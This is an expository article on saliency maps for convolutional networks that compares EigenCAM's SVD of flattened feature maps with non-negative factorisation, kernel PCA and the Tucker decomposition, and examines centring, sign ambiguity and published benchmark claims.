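# Tucker decomposition and matrix factorisation of convolutional feature maps for visual explanations

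## Feature maps, channel weights and the singular value decomposition

A convolutional neural network processes an image through a series of layers, most of which slide small learned filters across the previous layer's output. For one image, such a layer outputs a three-way array of numbers, with one axis for the filters and two for position in the image. To show which parts of the image mattered to the network's output, researchers often reduce this array to a heat map, called a saliency map, and lay it over the image. EigenCAM, which Muhammad and Yeasin introduced in *Eigen-CAM* (2020), flattens the array into a matrix and factorises that. The Tucker decomposition instead keeps all three axes and factorises the array as a tensor, the general name for an array with any number of axes.

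Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024) argue in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* that decomposing feature maps as a tensor gives better explanations than flattening them into a matrix, and report an improvement of roughly 50% over EigenCAM. The abstract of the journal version, *CNN Interpretability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2025), gives the same figure. It is harder to say whether the tensor algebra produced the improvement, and much of the answer depends on how well the flattened matrix already performs.

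### What a convolutional layer outputs

Each filter produces one grid of responses, called a channel, with large values where the filter's pattern is present and small values where it is absent. A layer with C filters outputs C channels, each with H rows and W columns, which together form the C × H × W feature map tensor.

Early layers have few channels and many positions, and late layers have the reverse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first group of residual blocks (small stacks of layers whose input gets added back to their output) ends in 256 channels of 56 × 56 positions. The last group ends in 2,048 channels of 7 × 7, or 100,352 numbers. By design, the number of filters doubles whenever the side of the grid halves. A convolutional layer's computing time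 grows with the product of the number of positions, input channels and output channels. Halving both sides of the grid cuts the number of positions to a quarter, which offsets the doubling of both channel counts.

So the late layers hold a lot of information about *what* is in the picture but little about *where* it is. Each of the 49 positions stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels and responds to an even larger area. People mostly use the late layers anyway, because heat maps computed pixel by pixel tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out, and the coarse grids carry more of the information that tells classes apart. But in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) suspected that GoogLeNet's 7 × 7 grid kept it from locating objects accurately, so they removed layers to get a 14 × 14 grid.

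The signs of the entries in the feature maps also matter. Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. ResNet applies it at the end of each block, after the addition, so the feature map tensor of a ResNet block has no negative entries. ConvNeXt, the subject of *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), has only one activation function per block, a smoother relative of ReLU called GELU. It is inside the block rather than at the end, so the block's output can have either sign. A negative entry multiplied by a negative weight produces a bright spot on the heat map, which cannot happen with a ResNet.

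### Where the weights come from

To get from 2,048 grids to one, multiply each channel by a number and add them all up:

M(x, y) = w₁F₁(x, y) + w₂F₂(x, y) + … + w_C F_C(x, y)

Here F_k is channel k, and the C numbers w₁ to w_C form the channel weight vector. The result M, enlarged to the size of the image, is a class activation map. Everything on the right except the weights is already there once the network has processed the image, so the methods in this family differ mainly in where they get the weights. (Some also clip negative values or rescale at the end, and these finishing steps can matter more than they look.)

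Zhou and colleagues took their channel weights from the classifier itself. In the networks they used, global average pooling reduces each channel of the last convolutional layer to its average over all positions, and a final layer computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of those averages. Because averaging and weighting are both linear, one can instead sum the weighted channels into a map first and then average that map over positions. Up to a constant factor, the class score is the sum of the map's entries, and each entry is that position's contribution to the score. Different classes have different weights and hence different maps. For one of their photographs, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

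That derivation only works for networks built this way. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to other architectures. It computes the gradient of a class score with respect to every entry of the feature map tensor, then averages the gradients over positions to get one weight per channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels and applies ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class.

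Channel weights can also be computed without gradients. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) describes two methods that do this. Score-CAM masks the input image with a channel and uses the resulting class score as that channel's weight, while Ablation-CAM blanks out a channel and measures how much the class score changes. Like the gradient-based methods, both are label-dependent, meaning that they require a choice of class, either the true one or the network's top prediction.

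Label-independent weights are computed from the feature map tensor alone, without a class, score or gradient. The drawback is that the photograph of the dome gets the same map whichever class is being explained. The same 2025 paper notes that EigenCAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction, and the same is true of any method that does not use the classifier. Such a map shows what dominates a layer's response to an image. This is a weaker kind of explanation than the one Zhou and colleagues could offer, and it seems best to distinguish the two.

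The loss is worth accepting for self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, for instance by learning to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Such a network outputs an encoding, a list of numbers in which no entry stands for a class, so there is no "dog" score to differentiate.

Selvaraju and colleagues allow Grad-CAM to use any differentiable output in place of the class score. For a self-supervised network, *Impact of Language Guidance* (2025) used the usual workaround of training a linear probe, a single linear classifier on top of the network, with labelled images and then running Grad-CAM on the true class. But this requires labels again, and the map then depends on the probe as well as on the network. Other researchers have taken the gradient of the self-supervised training loss, but Bouayed and colleagues object that this loss, and therefore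 the map, depends heavily on the batch size and on the image alterations used. Channel weights computed from the feature map tensor alone avoid both problems.

### The channel unfolding and its singular vectors

EigenCAM uses only the feature tensor. It flattens each channel into a row and stacks the rows into a matrix A, called the channel unfolding, with C rows and HW columns (2,048 by 49 for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50). The matrix keeps every value but no longer shows which positions were neighbours. In a 7 × 7 grid, for example, the position in column 8 of A lies directly below the position in column 1, but nothing in the matrix marks this. Bouayed and colleagues hope to recover this spatial information.

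In this notation the class activation map is wᵀA, the weight vector times the matrix, which gives 49 numbers that form a 7 × 7 grid. The energy of an array is the sum of its squared entries. For a map, it measures the overall strength of the response, regardless of sign. This energy grows when the weights are scaled up, so a fair comparison between weight vectors has to fix their length at 1.

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

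A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each uᵢ is a list of C channel weights and each vᵢ a list of HW position values. The uᵢ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are non-negative and come in decreasing order. Every real matrix has such a decomposition. A 2,048 × 49 matrix has at most 49 non-zero singular values, however many channels there are. (Whether textbooks call uᵢ a "left" or a "right" singular vector depends on which way round the matrix lies, and papers on saliency maps are not consistent about it. "Channel singular vector" is safer.)

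Princeton University's *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* gives a more useful definition, which finds the singular vectors greedily. For channels, u₁ is the weight vector w of length 1 that maximises the length of wᵀA, and σ₁ is that maximum length. The next vector, u₂, maximises the same length among unit vectors perpendicular to u₁, which gives σ₂, and so on. Since wᵀA is the class activation map, u₁ is the unit weight vector whose map has the most energy, σ₁². That map is σ₁v₁ᵀ.

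A case small enough to do by eye has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The first responds in the top row, with values 3 and 4. The second responds only at the bottom left, with value 2. The unfolding is

```
channel 1:   3   4   0   0
channel 2:   0   0   2   0
```

The channels never respond at the same position, so the rows are perpendicular and the singular values are their lengths, √(9 + 16) = 5 and 2. Weights (a, b) with a² + b² = 1 give the map (3a, 4a, 2b, 0), whose energy is 25a² + 4b². Equal weights give an energy of 14.5. The maximum is 25 = 5², with all the weight on channel 1, so u₁ = (1, 0) and the heat map is channel 1 alone.

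The bottom-left corner is missing from the map given by the first singular vector. If a classifier had relied entirely on channel 2, the map of Zhou and colleagues would show only that corner, while the map from the first singular vector would show everything except it. When channels overlap, the first vector mixes them. For example, two identical copies of channel 1 would get equal weights of about 0.71 each, with a singular value of √50. The first singular vector therefore emphasises strong responses that many channels share.

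### The limit on any single weight vector

According to the Eckart–Young theorem, from a 1936 paper by Carl Eckart and Gale Young, the sum of the first k terms of the SVD is a best approximation to A among matrices of rank at most k, as measured by the sum of squared errors. A matrix has rank at most k if it is a sum of at most k pieces of the form "column times row". The error is the sum of the remaining squared singular values, σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ and so on.

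For saliency maps the case that matters is k = 1. Any unit weight vector u gives an approximation to A of rank 1, namely u(uᵀA), and by Pythagoras the energy splits cleanly:

energy of A = energy of uᵀA + squared error

The University of Edinburgh's *Best-fit Subspaces and Singular Value Decomposition (1)* (2019) makes the same argument about fitting a line to points. The total is fixed, so minimising the points' distances from the line is the same as maximising their projections onto it. By the theorem, the error cannot fall below the total minus σ₁², so the energy of uᵀA cannot exceed σ₁² for any u. This bound also follows directly from writing the energy as (u·u₁)²σ₁² + (u·u₂)²σ₂² + …, because the squared factors add up to at most 1 and σ₁² is the largest of the σᵢ².

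No unit channel vector captures more of a matrix's energy than its first singular vector u₁, and if σ₁ > σ₂, every unit vector other than ±u₁ captures less. This is true regardless of the method used to find the other vector. It is also true whether the energy is measured on the tensor or on its unfolding, since both contain the same numbers.

Bouayed and colleagues write that their tensor method captures more variance in the first singular vector. If variance means the energy of the feature map tensor along one channel direction, this cannot be right, because the singular value decomposition of the flattened matrix already captures the maximum. A tensor method might still yield a better heat map, since the map with the most energy is not necessarily the one a user wants, but the improvement would have to come from something other than captured energy.

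The measure used to compare the two decompositions may be part of the trouble. Bouayed and colleagues plot the first singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, and they read this singular-value share as the amount of variance the first vector encodes. The energy share is different because it divides the square of the first singular value by the sum of the squares. In the two-channel example, the singular-value share is 5/7, or 71%, and the energy share is 25/29, or 86%.

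With 49 singular values, the gap can be much wider, and the two measures can even rank matrices in opposite orders. If a matrix has a first singular value of 10 and 48 others equal to 1, its singular-value share is 10/58, about 17%, because the small values add 48 to the denominator. Its energy share is 100/148, about 68%. A second matrix with only two non-zero singular values, both equal to 10, has a share of 50% on both measures. The second matrix therefore appears about three times as concentrated in its first direction when measured by singular-value share, even though that direction holds a smaller share of the energy than in the first matrix.

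## Saliency maps from flattened feature maps

EigenCAM does little more than use the first singular vector as its channel weights. Muhammad and Yeasin wanted a map that would work even when the classifier is wrong. They argue that methods that start from a class score assume the network chose the right class. A network may learn good features but the wrong decision boundary in its last layers, so they leave those layers out and look for the strongest pattern in the features.

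### EigenCAM step by step

1. Run the image through the network and record the feature map tensor of one layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Flatten it into a matrix O with one row per position and one column per channel, which gives 49 × 2,048 for ResNet-50. This is the channel unfolding A turned on its side.
3. Compute the SVD, O = UΣVᵀ, and take the first column of V. This is the first right singular vector, a list of 2,048 numbers.
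4. Multiply O by that vector, which gives one number per position.
5. Reshape the 49 numbers into a 7 × 7 grid, rescale them to a fixed range and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Because O is the transpose of A, the first right singular vector of O is the channel singular vector u₁, and the map is σ₁v₁. The method takes one pass through the network and one SVD.

The notation in the paper is looser than this. Muhammad and Yeasin write O as the image multiplied by the "combined weight matrix" of all the layers so far. In a network with ReLUs, that matrix depends on the image, so in practice O has to be the layer's recorded output. They also call the first singular vector a principal component. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally subtracts the mean of each variable before the SVD, but their formulas omit this step, and the omission matters a good deal.

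### The original experiments

The main test was object localisation on the 50,000 validation images of ILSVRC, the standard ImageNet classification benchmark. Muhammad and Yeasin kept the part of each map above a threshold, drew a box around the largest remaining patch and compared it with a human annotator's box. The threshold was between 5% and 15% of the maximum, depending on the network, and they do not say how they chose it. They compared EigenCAM with Grad-CAM, the original class activation maps (CAM), plain backpropagation of the class score to the pixels, and CNN Fixations, which traces strong activations back from the class to the image. They also tested cMWP, which never came first. The table gives error rates in per cent.

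| Network | EigenCAM | Best other method | EigenCAM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.02 | 65.17 (backpropagation) | 12.15 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.28 | 57.53 (CNN Fixations) | 11.25 |
| VGG-16 | 47.67 | 55.22 (CNN Fixations) | 7.55 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.07 | 55.37 (CAM) | 0.30 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.26 | 48.34 (CAM) | −6.92 |

The abstract's "up to 12% improvement" is the AlexNet figure. The text claims a 2.7% improvement for DenseNet, but the table shows 0.3 points. On ResNet-101, EigenCAM performed worse than both CAM and CNN Fixations.

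The comparison is also not like for like, because Muhammad and Yeasin copied the numbers for every other method except Grad-CAM from an earlier paper. They say that those numbers cover only correct predictions, whereas EigenCAM's cover the whole validation set. If the earlier evaluation left out misclassified images, the other methods had an easier set and EigenCAM's lead is understated. If it counted misclassified images as failures, which is common for this kind of score, misclassification worsened the other methods' scores but not EigenCAM's. EigenCAM leads by the most on AlexNet, the weakest of the five classifiers, and trails on ResNet-101, the strongest. This pattern fits the second possibility better but doesn't prove it.

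Muhammad and Yeasin also altered some images with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for a small change that will flip a classifier's decision. In the two examples they print, the Grad-CAM and CNN Fixations maps changed, but the EigenCAM maps stayed almost identical. They infer that adversarial noise mainly affects the fully connected layers at the end of the network. They report no scores for this test, and the inference also seems weak. If the Grad-CAM map is computed for the predicted class, it should change when the prediction does. EigenCAM keeps only one direction in the space of channels, so the noise could alter the other directions enough to flip the class without visibly changing the map.

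In the abstract of a 2021 journal version, Muhammad and Yeasin also claim an average improvement of 13% in weakly supervised segmentation and an improvement of at least 15% in generating object proposals. They call the method "class discriminative", which seems inconsistent with an algorithm that never receives a class as input.

### Centring in the common software

Many people use EigenCAM through pytorch-grad-cam, a Python library by Jacob Gildenblat and contributors. The method's entry on the library's PyPI page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, reads "no class discrimination, but seems to give great results". The library's version of EigenCAM differs slightly from the one in the paper.

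The EigenCAM class is only a few lines long. In the copy that Hugging Face hosts as *AURA_CXR / pytorch_grad_cam /eigen_cam.py*, it passes the feature maps to a function named `get_2d_projection` and returns the result. AiTLAS, a toolbox for analysing satellite images, includes a port of that function. The function flattens the tensor as above and subtracts each channel's mean over positions. It computes the SVD of the centred matrix and projects it onto the first right singular vector. Later, the code sets negative values to zero, subtracts the minimum and divides by the maximum.

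To see what the subtraction does, let m be the list of the C channel means and N the number of positions. A unit weight vector u gives a map whose average value is u·m. The energy of any list of N numbers is N times the square of its mean plus N times its variance, so

energy of uᵀA = N(u·m)² + N × (variance of the map over positions)

EigenCAM as published maximises the whole right-hand side, while the library maximises only the variance. After a ReLU, all the channel means are zero or positive, and the first term is often the larger one. The uncentred vector then leans towards m, the average activation pattern, and gives high weight to channels that respond strongly across the image. Centring removes that average, so the centred vector gives the channel combination that varies most between positions. If every position had the same feature vector, the published method would return a uniformly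 bright map, but the library's centred matrix would be all zeros.

The earlier 2 × 2 example, with channel 1 at 3 and 4 in the top row and channel 2 at 2 in the bottom left, shows how far apart the two can be. The channel means are 1.75 and 0.5, and subtracting them changes the weights from (1, 0) to about (0.95, −0.31). The negative weight appears because the channels respond in different places, so that counting channel 2 against channel 1 increases the contrast. The maps are:

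```
                         top row          bottom row
not centred            3.00   4.00       0.00   0.00
centred                1.34   2.29      −2.13  −1.51
centred, sign flipped −1.34  −2.29       2.13   1.51
```

The values in a centred map always sum to zero. Clipping the negative values leaves only the positions that were above the map's average, so an object with a weak response can disappear from the map.

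### Which side of the contrast

The last two rows of that table are equally valid, because reversing the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together leaves the SVD term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ unchanged. After clipping and rescaling, the centred map has values of 0.59 and 1 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row. With the sign flipped, the top row is zero and the bottom row has values of 1 and 0.71. The second-brightest spot is then the bottom right corner, where neither channel responded.

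No mathematical rule picks between the two signs. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, note that the sign is a by-product of steps that keep the computation numerically stable and might as well be random. Two standard MATLAB routines returned opposite signs for the first three singular vectors of the same 4 × 4 matrix. When Bro and colleagues computed "eigenfaces" (singular vectors of a collection of face photographs) from random subsets of 200 out of 265 images, some faces came out as photographic negatives in some runs but not others.

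They also report a behaviour that probably explains why the library uses centring. The first singular vector of a matrix with only positive entries has entries of a single sign, and MATLAB's routine at the time always returned the all-negative version. That routine used LAPACK, a standard package of linear algebra routines, as does the NumPy function in the AiTLAS port. An uncentred map of ReLU features may therefore come out entirely negative, and clipping would turn it completely black. A comment in the code gives this reason, saying that without centring "the image returned is negative". A centred map has both positive and negative values, so part of it always remains after clipping. Reversing the sign of the uncentred map would also have solved the problem, and the right sign is obvious in that case. A centred map with the wrong sign is harder to notice than a black image because it still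 looks like an ordinary heat map.

Bro and colleagues propose choosing the sign that makes the singular vector point the same way as most of the data. For a channel singular vector u, they take its inner product with each column of the matrix, square it, restore its original sign and add up the results. If the sum is negative, they flip u. They do the same for the position vector and the rows, and if the two disagree, they follow the sum with the larger absolute value. An *Erratum* (2008) concerns the step in the printed algorithm that handles such disagreements, so it is worth consulting before implementing the rule. They warn that the sign remains nearly arbitrary when a sum is near zero, which centred data can cause. In the 2 × 2 example, the sum over positions is 0.27, against a total energy of 13.88. The sum over channels is clearer, at about 11.3, and happens to favour the top row as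 well.

*Seg-Eigen-CAM* (Chung and Ying, 2025) adapts EigenCAM to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and uses a simpler rule to choose the map's sign. It flips the sign if the map's minimum is negative and larger in absolute value than its maximum. Before the SVD, it multiplies each activation by the absolute value of its gradient. With ReLU features, these products are never negative, so without centring, the first map's values all share one sign and the rule always gives the correct sign.

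On a centred map, the same rule can fail when the object covers most of the positions. Suppose an object covers 40 of the 49 positions, and the map has one value on the object and another on the background. Because the map sums to zero, the background's value must have the opposite sign to the object's and 40/9, or about 4.4, times its magnitude. The rule then makes the background positive. So does the sum over positions in the method of Bro and colleagues, although their sum over channels may outweigh it. Both the rule and the sum over positions favour the smaller region, which is sensible for a bird in the sky but wrong for a close-up of a face.

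Another option is to take absolute values, which removes the need to choose a sign. Another file of the library, copied on Hugging Face, does this when it uses the EigenCAM projection to find channels worth testing. This is harmless for ReLU features without centring. If the features are centred, positions on both sides of the contrast become bright and those near the average become dark. In the 2 × 2 example, the top left corner, which has an activation of 3, would be the darkest point. The Tucker Saliency Map also takes absolute values, so differences in centring and clipping could affect its published scores against EigenCAM.

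### Several orthogonal maps

A single map is often not enough. *CAManim* (2023) shows a photograph of a dog and a cat in which EigenCAM highlighted the dog even though the target class was the cat. Muhammad and Yeasin suggest looking at further components, and they show photographs in which the first and second components highlight different objects. But someone then has to decide which component belongs to which class. *CAManim* calls this hand-engineering and data leakage, since the user needs to know the answer to pick the map.

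*DecomCAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts like Grad-CAM, by multiplying each channel by the average gradient of the class score. It keeps the P channels with the largest total gradients and drops the rest as likely noise. It then flattens these channels, computes their SVD, and projects them onto the first Q channel singular vectors instead of only the first. The resulting Q maps are orthogonal, meaning that for any two maps, the products of their values at matching positions sum to zero. For a picture matched with the phrase "dog wearing a shirt", some maps highlight the dog and others the shirt.

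*Decom-CAM* (2023), an earlier version, gives the full formulas for combining the sub-maps into one map. The method rescales each sub-map to run from 0 to 1, then uses it to make a composite picture that is sharp where the sub-map is bright and blurred elsewhere. The sub-map's contribution is the composite's class score minus that of the fully blurred picture. A softmax turns the contributions into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the final map is the weighted sum of the sub-maps. This takes one pass through the network per sub-map, whereas Score-CAM needs one per channel, or 2,048 for the last layer of ResNet-50.

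Yang and colleagues report that both versions produce more precise maps than earlier methods. The approach seems to me a reasonable answer to EigenCAM's dog-and-cat problem only in the label-dependent case, because both the gradients and the weights require a class.

The sign problem also remains, since the 2023 formulas contain no rule for it. Reversing a sub-map's sign before rescaling it to the range 0 to 1 turns every value h into 1 − h, so the composite picture would be sharp in the wrong places. The resulting low score would reduce the sub-map's weight, but a softmax never reduces a weight to zero.

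Orthogonality also limits what the sub-maps can look like. If all values of the first sub-map are positive, any map orthogonal to it must contain both positive and negative values. The later sub-maps therefore contrast regions with each other, even if the data are not centred.

### Parts that only add

Consider a photograph with one position on a dog and one on a cat, and three channels: one for fur, one for the dog's snout and one for the cat's ears. The unfolding is

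```
              dog   cat
fur            1     1
snout          1     0
ears           0     1
```

The singular vectors do not reliably isolate the dog, with or without centring. Without centring, the first gives a map that is equally bright on both animals, and the second gives "dog minus cat", with channel weights proportional to snout minus ears. With centring, the first gives "dog minus cat", but its sign is arbitrary, so the clipped map can show either animal.

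Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) does produce that map. It approximates the matrix as A ≈ BH, where B has C rows and k columns, H has k rows and one column per position, and both are non-negative. Each column of B is a channel pattern, and the matching row of H is its heat map. With k = 2, the table above splits exactly into the pattern "fur and snout" on the dog and the pattern "fur and ears" on the cat. This is the only exact non-negative split into two parts, up to scaling and order, because the snout channel is zero on the cat and the ears channel is zero on the dog.

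The parts are easier to read because nothing in them cancels. In a row of H, the pattern is present at bright spots and absent at dark ones. In an orthogonal direction, a value near zero may mean that nothing responded or that two strong responses offset each other. The parts for dogs and cats can also share the fur channel, whereas singular vectors have to be perpendicular even though the features of dogs and cats are not.

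NMF has drawbacks that the SVD does not. The user must choose k, and a different k can change all of the parts, whereas computing one more singular vector leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The usual algorithms can reach different solutions from different starting points. The parts have no natural order, so NMF doesn't determine which one should be the saliency map. By the Eckart–Young theorem, k non-negative parts can never fit the matrix better than the first k terms of the SVD. NMF also needs non-negative features, so it suits the output of a ResNet block but not that of a ConvNeXt block.

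Deep Feature Factorization, which Edo Collins, Radhakrishna Achanta and Sabine Süsstrunk introduced in 2018, applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to feature maps. PyPI lists it in the same library as EigenCAM. Yang and colleagues describe it as a use of SVD, apparently by mistake. It decomposes the activations of a set of images together, so a pattern found in one image can be matched with regions in the others. EigenCAM cannot do this because it computes a new u₁ for each image, and the first components of two images may be unrelated. CRAFT, a 2023 method by Thomas Fel and colleagues, applies NMF to crops of images from one class and then estimates how much each component matters to the class score.

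Dictionary learning relaxes the factorisation further. The columns of B, called atoms, may outnumber the channels, but only a few atoms may be active at each position. A common approach is to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in H. A sparse autoencoder does much the same with a small neural network that computes H directly from the activations. Every atom still has its own heat map, and an atom learned from many images can keep one meaning across all of them. But this requires a collection of images and a training run, and it yields hundreds or thousands of maps where EigenCAM yields one. It is better suited to finding which patterns a layer uses than to showing where to look in a particular image.

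### Other label-independent methods

*KPCA-CAM* (Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues, 2024) replaces ordinary PCA with kernel PCA. It compares the feature vectors of every pair of positions with a similarity function, called a kernel, and stores the results in a matrix K. The map is KV₁, where V₁ is the first eigenvector of K. The method uses no labels or gradients, which makes it an obvious test of Bouayed and colleagues' claim that EigenCAM is "the only notable label-independent alternative" to methods that need a class.

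If the kernel is the inner product, then K = AᵀA, its first eigenvector is v₁, and the map is σ₁²v₁, which is the published EigenCAM map up to scale. Karmani and colleagues instead use a radial basis function kernel, which depends on the distance between two feature vectors, and a sigmoid kernel, tanh(γx·y + r) with γ = 0.1. With these nonlinear kernels, the map is generally no longer a weighted sum of channels, so KPCA-CAM has no channel weight vector.

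They tested the maps on 5,000 ILSVRC images, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the annotated box by at least 50%. These are the accuracies in per cent on images that the network classified correctly:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 28.32 | 55.08 | 39.80 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.94 | 69.54 | 61.49 |
| KPCA-CAM, radial basis function | 63.48 | 63.95 | 58.13 |
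| KPCA-CAM, sigmoid | 72.46 | 72.35 | 69.27 |

EigenCAM came last on all three networks. Muhammad and Yeasin had reported an error of 47.67% on VGG-16, or an accuracy of about 52%, nearly twice what Karmani and colleagues found. The image sets and thresholds differ, but the gap is large for what is supposed to be the same method. Karmani and colleagues observe that EigenCAM's maps highlight the object but miss parts of it. Clipping at the average would produce this effect, but that explanation is only a guess, because they cite pytorch-grad-cam without saying which implementation of EigenCAM they ran.

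The sigmoid kernel may have the opposite effect. It flattens large similarities (with r = 0, an inner product of 20 gives 0.96 and one of 200 gives 1.00), so a very strong response adds little more to the map than a moderate one. This would tend to spread the bright region over the whole object and improve the box. The advantage disappears on a test that doesn't use boxes. Karmani and colleagues blurred the most salient 25% of each image and measured how much the network's confidence changed. On VGG-16, the change was −54.84 for EigenCAM and −55.05 for the sigmoid version. On ResNet-50, it was −44.18 and −44.21. EigenCAM did slightly better on DenseNet-161, at −33.67 against −32.30.

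So Bouayed and colleagues' claim is too strong. KPCA-CAM appeared at about the same time as their preprint, so they could understandably have missed it, but Deep Feature Factorization was already six years old. The library also includes FEM, a gradient-free method that marks activations a set number of standard deviations above the mean. A narrower claim may be right, namely that EigenCAM is the only one of these methods that factorises a single image's features into one channel weight vector.

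Matrix methods are now in routine use. Version 1.5.7 of pytorch-grad-cam includes EigenCAM, KPCA-CAM, Deep Feature Factorization and the method of Chung and Ying. It can also remove noise from other methods' results by taking the first principal component of their weighted channels. Much of the newer work restores class information. EigenGradCAM multiplies the activations by gradients before taking the first component. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* proposes PCA-Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that contribute to each principal component of a dense layer. Other work changes the factorisation itself, as in *GFR CAM Gram Schmidt Feature Reduction for Hierarchical Class Activation Maps* (2025).

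The factorisations described here, from EigenCAM to NMF, treat the positions as an unordered list. Shuffling the 49 columns of the unfolding, computing the SVD and then restoring their order would give the same map, apart from a possible change of sign.

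## The Tucker decomposition and the saliency maps built on it

The Tucker decomposition finds separate sets of directions for the rows of the grid, its columns and the channels. Ledyard Tucker developed it in the 1960s for psychological data with three axes, such as the scores of many people on many traits under several methods of measurement. Kolda and Bader (2009), in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, describe it as a higher-order form of principal component analysis. Each axis of a tensor is called a mode. In the feature map tensor, the channels are mode 1, the rows are mode 2 and the columns are mode 3.

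### Multiplying along one mode

The mode product multiplies a tensor by a matrix along a single axis. For channels, take the list of C numbers at one position of the grid, multiply it by a matrix M with C columns, and put the result back at that position. Then do the same at every other position. If M has J rows, the result has J channels instead of C, on the same grid:

(F ×₁ M)ⱼ(x, y) = Mⱼ₁F₁(x, y) + Mⱼ₂F₂(x, y) + … + Mⱼ_C F_C(x, y)

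This is the formula for a class activation map, with row j of M as the channel weights. A matrix with J rows therefore produces J maps, and a single row wᵀ produces one. The operation multiplies M by the channel unfolding A and reshapes the product MA into a tensor.

The products ×₂ and ×₃ work the same way, but ×₂ acts on the H numbers down each column of a channel's grid, and ×₃ acts on the W numbers along each row. Kolda and Bader note that products along different modes can be applied in any order.

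### Three sets of directions and a core

The Tucker decomposition writes the feature map tensor as

F = G ×₁ A⁽¹⁾ ×₂ A⁽²⁾ ×₃ A⁽³⁾

where the three factor matrices A⁽¹⁾, A⁽²⁾ and A⁽³⁾ have perpendicular columns of length 1, and G is the core tensor. (The superscripts distinguish the factors from the unfolding A.) For the last layer of ResNet-50, the full-size version has these parts:

| Part | Shape | Meaning |
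|---|---|---|
| A⁽¹⁾ | 2,048 × 2,048 | each column is a channel direction, a list of 2,048 channel weights |
| A⁽²⁾ | 7 × 7 | each column is a pattern over the seven rows of the grid |
| A⁽³⁾ | 7 × 7 | each column is a pattern over the seven columns of the grid |
| G | 2,048 × 7 × 7 | each entry is the strength of one combination of the three |

A row pattern and a column pattern together make a picture on the grid, in which each cell is its row's value times its column's value. If the row pattern is large in rows 1 and 2 and the column pattern is large in columns 3 to 5, the picture is a bright rectangle near the top. A diagonal streak requires adding several such pictures. The core entry g with indices p, q and r is the amount of channel direction p in the picture made from row pattern q and column pattern r. Adding up all the combinations restores F exactly.

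The full-size version takes up more space than F, since A⁽¹⁾ alone has about 4.2 million entries and F has only 100,352. A truncated version compresses F by keeping fewer directions per mode. With 10 channel directions and three patterns each for rows and columns, the core shrinks to 90 numbers and the factors to 20,522, about a fifth of the original in total, but the result only approximates F. Most columns of the full-size A⁽¹⁾ are not needed even to rebuild F exactly. The channel unfolding has at most 49 non-zero singular values, so 49 channel directions are enough. The other 1,999 columns are multiplied by zeros, so they can be any vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other and to the first 49.

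This definition doesn't determine the factors uniquely. Kolda and Bader point out that one can transform the core along any mode and undo the change in that mode's factor without affecting the fit. A phrase such as "the first channel direction" is therefore undefined until a further rule fixes the columns and their order.

### The higher-order SVD

De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000), in *A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition*, supply such a rule, which they call the higher-order SVD, or HOSVD. The procedure goes back to the first of three methods that Tucker published in 1966, when he worried that a 300 × 300 eigenvalue problem "may exceed computer capacity". It has four steps:

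1. Unfold F along the channels into a 2,048 × 49 matrix, compute its SVD, and use the left singular vectors as the columns of A⁽¹⁾.
2. Unfold F along the rows into a 7 × 14,336 matrix, in which each row holds every value from one row of the grid, across all channels. Its left singular vectors give A⁽²⁾.
3. Do the same for the columns of the grid to get A⁽³⁾.
4. Compute the core by multiplying F by the transposed factors: G = F ×₁ A⁽¹⁾ᵀ ×₂ A⁽²⁾ᵀ ×₃ A⁽³⁾ᵀ.

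A truncated HOSVD keeps only the first few singular vectors in steps 1 to 3. The three SVDs are independent. The one in step 1 is the SVD that EigenCAM computes when it does not centre the data.

The core from step 4 has two properties, which De Lathauwer and colleagues prove for tensors with any number of modes. It is all-orthogonal, meaning that for any two different slices across the same mode, such as the 7 × 7 slices for channel directions 1 and 2, the products of their matching entries sum to zero. It is also ordered, meaning that the energy of the slices across each mode never increases as their index rises. The square root of a slice's energy is its norm, and the norms of the slices across a mode are that mode's singular values.

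The singular values can be read off the slices of the core. Channel direction p, used as a weight vector, gives a map on the grid, and slice p is the same map written in terms of the row and column patterns instead of the individual rows and columns. The patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so this change amounts to a rotation, which preserves energy. The slice therefore has the same energy as the map, which is σₚ² by the definition of the SVD. The maps of different singular vectors are perpendicular, and a rotation preserves this, so the slices are perpendicular too. The same argument works for rows and columns.

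A tensor with three modes thus has three lists of singular values. The lists generally differ, but the squared values in each add up to the same total, the energy of F.

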